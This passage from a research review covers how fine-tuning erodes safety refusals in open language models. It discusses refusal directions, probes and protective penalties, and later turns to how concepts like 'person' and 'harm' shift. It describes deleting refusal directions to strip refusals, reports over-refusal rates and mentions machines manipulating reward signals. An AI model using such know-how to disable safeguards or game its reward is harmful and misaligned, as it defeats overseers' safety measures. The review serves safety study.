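Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a similar decline with other subjects. In *SafeAnchor*, they trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on medicine, law and then code. Their measure of safety, an average of scores for refusing harmful requests, being truthful and avoiding social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama-2 and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral. These figures are hard to compare with those in the table. The other study's Mistral model initially refused only about 48% of harmful requests, so it could not have scored above 83 on this average, even with perfect scores for truthfulness and bias.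 The two groups must have used different versions of Mistral, different requests or different standards of judgment.

### Why the loss is easy to miss

Judged only on the trained tasks, these updates looked successful. Mistral's score for completing code, which measures how closely its line matches the correct one, rose from 9.8 to 54.1 out of 100, and Llama's rose from 7.3 to 52.8. Both models also finished above their starting scores on summaries and science questions. A task's score usually fell a little when the model moved on to the next task, but the average loss from a task's best score was at most 2.3 points.

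Image generators can also lose safety after harmless fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for such models, calls this loss "silent" because harmful images return while the pictures often match their prompts as well as before or better.

Users may even welcome the change. Llama refused 72.4% of the 500 harmless requests that look dangerous before the updates, and an average of 12.3% after three updates. Mistral's refusal rate on the same set fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. Llama's rate on the easier harmless requests was already low and barely changed, from 4.8% to 4.1%. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also notes that harmless fine-tuning can reduce over-refusal.

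An update could similarly make the household robot less ready to stop for anything. It would then stop less often for coat stands, and Brenda might well call the update an improvement. She would have no reason to suspect that the robot had also become less likely to stop for Brian.

### Less able to recognise harm, or less ready to refuse

The updates reduced Llama's refusals of harmless requests more than its refusals of harmful ones. This suggests that Llama hadn't simply lost the ability to distinguish the two, which should have made its refusal rates more similar. On harmful requests from the same collection as the 500 harmless ones, its compliance rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. If everything it didn't carry out counts as a refusal, Llama originally refused 95.9% of the harmful requests and 72.4% of the harmless ones, a gap of 23.5 points. After the updates it refused 71.4% and 12.3%, a gap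 of 59.1 points.

A gap between percentages can mislead, because it has to shrink when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, corrects for this. It pictures the model giving each request a score for how harmful it seems and refusing every request above a cut-off. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The theory then separates the distance between the groups from the position of the cut-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals with these formulas:

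$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d*′ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A higher *c* means the model has a weaker overall tendency to refuse.

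Llama became far less ready to refuse (*c* rose from −1.17 to 0.30), and its refusals became more accurate (*d*′ rose from 1.14 to 1.73). Mistral also became less ready to refuse (*c* rose from 0.48 to 1.23), but its refusals became somewhat less accurate (*d*′ fell from 1.30 to 1.05).

In these figures, a vague or useless answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also had a second classifier count actual refusals on 60 of the harmful requests, in three of the six orders. By that count, Llama's refusals fell from 97% to 64%, but its *d*′ still rose, from 1.29 to 1.58. Mistral's refusals fell from 72% to 15%, and its *d*′ fell from 1.71 to 0.73. So the result for Llama still holds, but Mistral may have lost much of its ability to direct its refusals at the right requests. Sixty requests is a small sample, but that is unlikely to explain a drop as large as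 Mistral's.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that readiness to refuse is easy to change. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a user's message. The prompts affected *c* much more than *d*′, and all 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Since a few sentences of instruction can change a model's readiness to refuse without any training, it isn't surprising that training on thousands of helpful answers can change it too.

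A third explanation is that training leaves a model unable to answer sensibly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some models answered them with a single letter or word, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The choice of judge and test requests could also change the conclusion. By one judge's count, the two 8-billion-parameter models became more harmful early in training but ended close to where they had started.

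This is a serious worry for the sequential study, because its highest rates followed training on multiple-choice questions and no person checked the automatic judgments. A model that replied "B" to everything would also seem to have stopped refusing harmless requests. But such replies can't explain all of the results. Llama's rate after training on science questions alone was only 10.4%, so the multiple-choice format did not by itself produce a high rate. Training on code alone, which isn't multiple-choice, also raised harmful compliance. And a model that gave meaningless replies to everything would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often, whereas Llama's refusals became more selective.

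The better explanation for Llama is therefore that it became less ready to refuse, while the evidence for Mistral is mixed. For both models, *d*′ describes only the refusals. In *DataShield* (2026), models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests after harmless fine-tuning, but the models complied more. This suggests that a model can still recognise harmful requests even when it refuses fewer of them.

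### Replaying refusals or matching the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried two ways to prevent the loss. Both used the same 500 stored examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. Replay mixed these examples into every update and trained the model to give the stored answers. Distillation trained the model to match the original model's scores for each possible next word on these examples. The table shows the percentages after three updates, averaged over three of the six orders. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the final refusal direction and the original one.

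| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, hard set | Over-refusal, easier set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.737 |
| Mistral, with replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 0.718 |
| Mistral, with distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 0.976 |
| Mistral, with both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 0.960 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 | 1 |
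| Llama, tasks only | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 0.891 |
| Llama, with replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 0.827 |
| Llama, with distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 | 0.995 |
| Llama, with both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 0.992 |

Replay nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but it also raised Mistral's refusals of the hard harmless requests from about one in eight to two in three. By the signal detection formulas, replay moved Mistral's *c* from 0.48 to −1.24, while *d*′ rose only from 1.30 to 1.63, so replay mostly taught Mistral to refuse more of everything. More harmless examples might reduce this effect. In the two orders where the researchers tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples along with distillation, over-refusal on the hard set fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6.

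Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, including most of Mistral's harmful compliance and all of Llama's excessive caution. The scores on the trained tasks were too similar to help anyone choose between the different kinds of training. Mistral's average for code, for instance, was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every case.

The refusal direction would not help either, because its distance from the original direction shows that something has changed but not whether the model has become safer or more dangerous. For Mistral, training on the tasks alone turned the direction by about 42 degrees and training with replay turned it by about 44, yet one of the resulting models complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. Distillation turned the direction by only about 13 degrees but left a model that complied with 46.7%.

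Replay may have changed how refusal works in Llama. Deleting the refusal direction from the model trained with distillation removed 71% of its refusals, much as in the original model. Deleting it from the model trained with replay removed only 6%. The replay model may use several directions for refusal, or a single one that the researchers missed because they looked at only one layer.

The researchers also tried SafeLoRA, a method that edits an update after training. It compares the update with the change that the original safety training made to the model's weights, and reshapes the parts that don't fit. This cut Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on the hard set from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting had no effect on Mistral's harmful compliance, which ended at 72.4%. A stricter setting brought it down to 50.4% in the one order of updates they tried. They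 didn't measure how the edits affected performance on the trained tasks.

### Gentler training, larger models and commercial systems

The sequential study used only one learning rate, so it can't show how much damage a lower one would have avoided. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. But Fraser and colleagues, who also used LoRA adapters, trained at a tenth of the sequential study's learning rate, and harmful compliance still rose in every case. Lower learning rates and larger batches probably help, but developers can't rely on them alone.

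*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one pass through Dolly substantially increased harmfulness in larger models. Models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower scores of the two biggest models don't show that size protects a model, because the smallest was a Llama and the other two were Qwen models. The learning rate was two and a half times that of the sequential study.

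*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, includes two Qwen models and versions of them with extra medical training. That training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score fell more but was still slightly higher than the smaller model's.

Two other comparisons of medical models reached opposite results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that medical training raised the rate of unsafe answers by 59.6 points in UltraMedical and lowered it by 35.8 points in Aloe, whose developers had included safety examples in its training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models for controlling a patient-care robot, found UltraMedical safer after medical training and Aloe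 less safe. The two papers may have tested different versions of these models. Even so, a model family's good result on chat questions is weak evidence that it will be safe in a robot.

The evidence for commercial systems is more limited and older. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023. Fraser and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-4o-mini, but reported them separately because OpenAI gives customers little information about the training and little control over it. No comparable test of successive updates to a leading 2026 model seems to be public. The sequential results therefore apply most directly to open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after no more than three updates and with harmful requests that aren't designed to trick the model.

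Outside researchers may find it harder to fill this gap. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from organisations that had not used it before. According to an email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. The models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

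## Whether the concept is lost or only stops guiding behaviour

When an updated model carries out a harmful request that it used to refuse, there are three possible explanations. The update may have erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It may have moved the distinction, so that the model still represents it but later layers read from its old location. Or it may have disconnected the distinction from behaviour, so that the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway.

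In the earlier example of a model with two activations, harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Suppose this model refuses whenever the first activation is above 2. Erasure, a move and disconnection could each make it comply with harmful requests. Erasure would put harmful requests at (1, 1), the same average as harmless ones. A move might put them at (1, 3), which is just as far from the harmless ones as before but leaves the first activation too low to trigger refusal. Disconnection would leave them at (3, 1) and raise the cut-off to 4.

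The explanations call for different repairs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a damaged representation from an intact one that the model no longer uses. The damaged one needs more or better safety data, and the intact one needs a repair to the link with behaviour. The paper's own attempt to tell them apart with a probe failed, and its researchers withdrew it. Four other tests could separate the explanations:

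| Test | Erased | Moved | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new probe on the updated model | Fails | Works | Works |
| Run the old probe unchanged | Fails | Gets worse | Works |
| Ask the model whether the request is harmful | Wrong answer | Possibly wrong | Right answer |
| Hold the representation of harm in place during training | Refusal survives | Refusal survives | Refusal is still lost |

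### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Recognising harm can become disconnected from refusing only if the two are separate inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that chat software adds. Models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed those markers, which suggested that refusal takes shape there.

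The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where they accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were more like those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were more like those for other accepted requests. So the activations were grouped first by harm and then by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

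The researchers then added each direction to the models' activations on harmless requests, a technique called steering, and either direction made the models refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already reported that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. One steered model declined to explain the health benefits of yoga because it could be dangerous. So a refusal, even one that mentions danger, doesn't show whether steering changed the model's judgment or only its reply.

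To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a stronger impression of harm would push the answer towards "Certainly".

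A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may mainly produce words associated with refusing, and left open whether models have a deeper concept of declining. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

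Later work supports the separation, but its extent depends on where it is measured. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Signs of harm could also appear while the model was writing its answer, even if they were absent while it read the request. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports only weak alignment between harmfulness and a direction related to refusal.

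A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine expected by chance also depends on the position in the prompt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations at the point of decision vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so fairly high cosines can arise by chance. In the open model OLMo-3, the cosine between the directions for deciding to refuse and judging something morally wrong was 0.10, against a chance level of up to 0.41. In Qwen, the cosine was 0.32 against a chance level of up to 0.42, a much less convincing gap.

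Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3 gave stronger evidence. It cut refusals on the test from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's score for moral judgment (0.73 against 0.75). OLMo-3's developer publishes checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when each ability appeared. Moral distinctions were present early in the original training on raw text. The refusal direction arose almost entirely in the later training that turned the model into an assistant, and its cosine similarity with the nearest earlier direction was only 0.155.

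Models may differ in what their refusals depend on. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the model's broader moral distinctions. Llama-3.1 seemed to use the broader distinctions, and the result for Qwen was unclear. If these differences hold up, the same update could disconnect refusal in one model family and leave it working in another. Only OLMo-3 was put through the full causal test, which used 42 pairs of requests.

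### What remains after a model stops refusing

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal signal of harm stayed largely unchanged. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, ran a similar test on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. New probes trained on the updated models still separated harmful from harmless requests in the late layers, with an AUC above 0.97.

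This result is strong evidence that the distinction wasn't completely erased. It may still have moved within the model, since a new probe can find it in a different place. As the researchers acknowledge, the result also doesn't show that the original safety mechanism is intact. A probe might succeed by picking up differences in wording or topic that have nothing to do with what safety training taught. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, a probe for moral content scored 100% at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training, including stages before the model had learned to refuse. Because a probe can succeed before the model has a safety mechanism, its success later can't show that the mechanism has survived.

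The link between the concept and behaviour can also fail after a refusal has begun. Tian and colleagues trained one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen built for programming, on harmful code examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the probability that the model would begin by refusing was at least 90%, but it still produced harmful content in 22 of those cases.

Harmless training also seems to release an ability to produce harmful content that the model already had. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that removing weights used to generate harmful content before training on the Dolly dataset lowered harmfulness scores after training by 32% to 88%. This result fits well with the model keeping its concept of harm but no longer being guided by it. It would also fit the concept being lost, because a model that could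 no longer recognise harm would also stop suppressing the ability.

### One refusal direction, a cone or many

Whether refusal has "moved" depends on what refusal is inside the model, and researchers disagree about that. The simplest view is that it lies along a single direction. The main evidence is that adding this direction causes refusals and deleting it removes them. But in the sequential study, many refusals remained after this direction was deleted.

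Wollschläger and colleagues proposed in 2025 that refusal occupies a cone, the set of all combinations of several directions with no negative weights. Any such combination can produce a refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when the model runs, which is another reason not to infer independence from a low cosine similarity.

Another possibility is that the decision is spread over many directions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that, for 70 harmful requests, some refused and some not, a probe using all the activations predicted which were refused with an AUC of 0.85, 0.12 higher than the best single direction. These results are partly compatible, because a single direction may be enough to switch refusal on or off without carrying all the information behind the decision.

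Whether researchers track a single refusal direction or the whole set of directions that cause refusal affects what counts as movement. Suppose a model has three activations, and its refusal direction turns from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine is 0.6, so the direction has turned by 53 degrees. But if the model refuses in response to any mixture of the first two activations, the set of directions that cause refusal hasn't changed. A researcher who tracks only one of two refusal directions will also miss an update that destroys the other.

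A concept's direction can also move without damage to the concept, as the cosines in the sequential study suggested. One stage of OLMo-3's later training turned its moral directions by about 40 degrees, but the probe still detected moral content perfectly.

### Holding the refusal signal in place

When training both moves the refusal signal and makes a model less safe, the movement may not be the cause. A better test is to hold the signal in place during the same training and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

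Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten passes on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, recomputing the refusal direction along the way. In all three models, the direction drifted further from the original as training went on, with the largest change in the first pass and little in the last five. Drift generally grew with layer depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen, it was largest in the middle layers, though the direction also moved a good deal in the late layers.

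The researchers then added a penalty to the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, words}} \big|\, r\cdot x_{\text{now}} - r\cdot x_{\text{start}} \,\big|$$

Here *r* is the original refusal direction, and *x* is the activation for a word in the training data, measured before training and at the current point in training. The penalty, which grows with α, discourages changes in each activation's component along *r* but allows changes in every other direction. The table gives average harmful-compliance rates on six sets of requests, four of which contain requests disguised to make them harder to refuse. An automatic rule counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance.

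| Model | Original | Ordinary training | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong early penalty plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

The light penalty prevented 59% of the increase in Llama-2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama-3. Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one point of its level under ordinary training throughout. Movement along the refusal direction therefore seems to cause much of the loss in Llama-2 and Qwen2. In Llama-3, either most of the damage had another cause or the light penalty was too weak to prevent it. The strong early penalty prevented about half of Llama-3's increase, even though the researchers then removed it and trained normally.

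The last column is harder to interpret because it combines the safety examples with the penalty. For Llama-2, the safety examples alone brought the rate down to 35.3%, so the penalty clearly lowered it further. The study has no such comparison for the other two models.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, started from the cone view and proposed three mechanisms. The first is drift, in which harmful requests stop activating the original refusal directions. The second is distortion of the cone itself, whose directions turn or become unbalanced. The third is interference, in which training on the new task pushes activations along the refusal directions. Their main measures are

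$$\text{strength} = \lVert B_0^{\top} h\rVert, \qquad \text{cone drift} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*, \qquad \text{interference} = \frac{\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}$$

where *h* is the activation for a harmful request, *B*₀ holds the *k* original refusal directions, *B*ₜ holds those found after training, and Δ*h* is the change that a training step makes to *h*. The symbol ‖·‖ with a star adds up the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. Cone drift is therefore 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they are at right angles. A further measure, alignment, is the strength divided by the total length of *h*.

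RefusalGuard adds a penalty, weighted by λ, on changes to activations inside the original refusal space. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with strength scaled to 1 before training.

| Measure | Before training | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the refusal space | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Strength in the refusal space | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
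| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Harmful compliance | 7% | 41% | 12% |

A cone drift of 0.31 would result if every refusal direction turned by about 46 degrees. The interference is also large, since a random change would score about 0.03 with four refusal directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Stricter penalties lowered harmful compliance step by step, to 7% at the strictest setting, while the score on the trained task fell from 0.781 to 0.749. This is better evidence than the correlation between drift and compliance, because the researchers set the penalty themselves.

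The evidence for an unbalanced cone is weaker. Asif and Amiri report that standard training concentrated activity in one of the four directions, raising its average share from 0.31 to 0.53. They also report that average entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread, was 1.252 after training. Under the paper's definitions, an average top share of 0.53 limits average entropy to about 1.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

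Most of the main experiments used ten harmful examples, but the same pattern appeared with harmless data. After ordinary LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33% to 40% of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 3.5% to 5.5% and lost about two points of accuracy on the new task. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, though, because RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations instead.

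Both studies show that changes to the refusal signal help cause the loss of refusal. They don't show that the concept of harm has moved, because both penalties protect directions linked to refusing. Neither study's safety metrics include over-refusal, so they also can't show whether the protected models refuse the right requests. After the ten-example training, Llama complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests, yet its answers scored about 0.89 out of 1 for showing awareness that the request was harmful. That looks like disconnection, although a judge scored the text of the answers, not the activations.

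### Why the total amount of change is a poor guide

Limiting how far an update moves a model's activations overall may not keep the model safe, even if movement of the refusal signal matters. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting that distance. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Training on a harmless task without the limit moved the activations further.

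The weights showed the same pattern. Harmless training moved them by a distance of more than 2, while the limited harmful training moved them by less than 1. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful training, the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

These results show that we can't tell from distance alone whether an update is safe. In the two-number model, moving a harmful request from (3, 1) to (3, 11) is a change of 10 that leaves the refusal intact, while moving it from (3, 1) to (1, 1) is a change of only 2 that removes the refusal. The finding doesn't contradict RefusalGuard, because RefusalGuard measures movement in particular directions. The results also don't mean that harmful training normally changes a model less, since the researchers forced that training to find a short route.

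A second experiment by Lu and colleagues bears more directly on disconnection. They trained a model on data that was 10% harmful while holding its activations for a small set of harmful requests close to their original values, at one layer at a time. When they did this at layer 2, 76.8% of answers to other requests were harmful. The rate was 55.9% at layer 30 and fell to 5.8% only at layer 32, the last layer. They attribute this to the later layers' ability to learn to produce harmful answers even when the earlier ones change little.

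Disconnection predicts this result, but the test is incomplete because the researchers held activations in place for only a few requests. The activations for other harmful requests may have moved in the middle layers. The success at the last layer is also weak evidence about the concept of harm. Activations there directly determine the next word, so holding them in place is close to fixing the start of the answer.

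Du and colleagues found the opposite for their penalty, which worked better when applied to all layers than to the last one alone. Their method fixed one number for each word of harmless training data, while Lu and colleagues' method fixed the whole activation for harmful requests.

### Which explanation fits which models

For the Llama models, the evidence favours disconnection and suggests that changes to the refusal signal are a large part of the cause. Disconnection fits the more selective refusals of Llama-3-8B in the sequential study, and new probes could still detect harm in two other Llama models after they had almost stopped refusing. The Qwen results also favour disconnection, but they come mostly from training on harmful examples, which teaches compliance directly and so may break the link between harm and refusal in a different way from harmless data.

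The cause is less certain for Mistral, whose refusals became less selective. The updates may have partly erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but a less reliable link between recognising harm and refusing could also explain the change, because it would make refusals more random. Running new probes on the same Mistral checkpoints and asking them directly about harm could help to separate these possibilities.

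Showing that a concept has been erased would take much stronger evidence than a lost refusal or the failure of a probe trained before the model was updated. New probes would have to fail at every layer, or do no better than a simple classifier that sees only the words of the request. The model would also have to give wrong answers when asked directly about harm, and need about as many examples to relearn the distinction as a model that never had it. None of the experiments above found all of this.

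However, they mostly used requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A model could still tell those apart after losing the ability to judge some of the cases in between.

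## How the boundaries of "person" and "harm" can move

The boundary of a concept can move even when a model has forgotten nothing. Suppose the maker of the imagined household robot sells the same model to a hospital. The model learned what a person is from recordings of visible, healthy adults, and it still recognises all of them. In the hospital it meets four cases that the recordings didn't include: a relative on the telephone, an unconscious patient, an embryo in the fertility clinic, and a lifelike robot that breathes and answers questions so that nurses can practise on it.

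Three features always occurred together in the recordings, so any mixture of them would have identified the people. Suppose the model gives each feature a weight of one third and treats anything that scores above 0.5 as a person. It then mistakes the lifelike robot for a person, and the maker corrects this with an update on two examples. The robot has a target score of 0, and a visible adult has a target score of 1. The smallest change that fits both examples puts all the weight on living human cells.

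| Case | Human-like body in view | Responds to speech | Living human cells | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative on the telephone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Unconscious patient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Embryo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lifelike robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The update fixed the mistake, and the system still protects every adult. But it now also classifies the embryo as a person, although no embryo appeared in the training data. The boundary of "harm" moved too, because the system now counts discarding the embryo as killing someone. A test on adults and robots would show only the improvement. Whether the other change was a mistake is a moral question that nobody considered.

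### Translating values into a new model of the world

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a more drastic version of this problem. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things that a model uses to describe the world.

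De Blanc's solution translates each state of the new model back into the old one and then applies the old values. If *U* gives the value of every old state and φ is the translation, a new state *s* is worth *U*(φ(*s*)). The translation can be uncertain, so a new state may count as half one old state and half another. Its value is then the average of those two states' values.

To find φ, the procedure compares how the two models behave. Each model has a fixed number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a table *A* gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure also uses a translation in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. It searches for the pair of translations that makes this sum smallest:

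$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and *D* is the KL divergence, summed over the columns of each table. The terms with *T* measure how badly each model predicts the effects of actions in the other, and the terms with *A* do the same for sensor readings. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies tables whose sizes don't match.)

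De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten computer searches matched each end in the five-position model with the same end in the four-position model, and translated the new middle position as 50.3% the old second position and 49.6% the old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

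If the old values had risen steadily from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right, the new middle position would be worth about 1.5. An embryo could similarly be counted as half a person, which is arithmetically consistent but settles a moral dispute by averaging.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, is impractical when that list is long, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. The translation also depends only on how states behave, which is a deeper problem for "person". The method will translate a lifelike robot as a patient if the robot reacts to the hospital system exactly as a patient would, and it may translate an unconscious patient as furniture because the patient reacts to almost nothing.

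De Blanc also considered avoiding translation by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own sensor readings or a reward signal, which keep their meaning when the model of the world changes. But a reward signal is only a proxy for what people want, and the machine may learn to manipulate it.

In today's neural networks, the boundaries of concepts such as "person" and "harm" can move in small steps over many updates, so there may be no obvious crisis that would prompt anyone to translate the system's values into its new concepts. These networks also have no explicit list of states and values to translate.

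### Choosing between ways to extend a concept

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together, as happens in the hospital. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the concept sensibly to the new situation. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts on the idea, gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

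Armstrong's team has tried this with pictures. In the training set, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". Later pictures include smiling faces with "sad" and unsmiling faces with "happy". The system should detect the mismatch and offer both the expression and the written word as candidates for what the training labels meant, so that a person can choose.

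But a picture has far more than two features. Armstrong describes a simpler task in which each training picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also separate the two groups. Unlabelled pictures narrow the choice. If many show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the whole top digit and the whole bottom digit. In the hospital, unlabelled recordings of telephone calls and sleeping patients could show that bodies, speech and living cells do not always occur together. The system could then ask which of them matters before anyone gets hurt.

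Armstrong considers this the core of making AI safe, because no training set can cover every future situation. People have sometimes done it well. "All men are created equal" did not originally cover votes for women, but a fairly direct argument leads from one to the other. Human rights have been easy to extend partly because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. The fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, and there would be more disputes if Neanderthals had survived. Armstrong suggests drawing the boundary widely enough to include such borderline cases, or not creating them. The second option would work for a hospital's lifelike robot, but not for the embryos that a fertility clinic needs.

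Filan objected that there are endless ways to extend any concept. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it to stay high forever, but their past wishes also fit wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. When possible extensions conflict, Armstrong recommends actions that do reasonably well under all of them, but no action can satisfy both of these wishes once the blockchain is long enough. Armstrong replied that we should ignore such reversals unless something in the evidence points to them, and conceded that his cautious way of combining extensions was a placeholder rather than a full method.

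That reply works for the bank balance, where nobody has a reason to expect a reversal, but not for the embryo, where people have serious reasons on both sides. A cautious system could handle the dish gently whichever view is right. But if a couple asks the clinic to discard their stored embryos, one view forbids it and the other allows it, so even refusing the couple takes a side.

### When a learner simplifies its values

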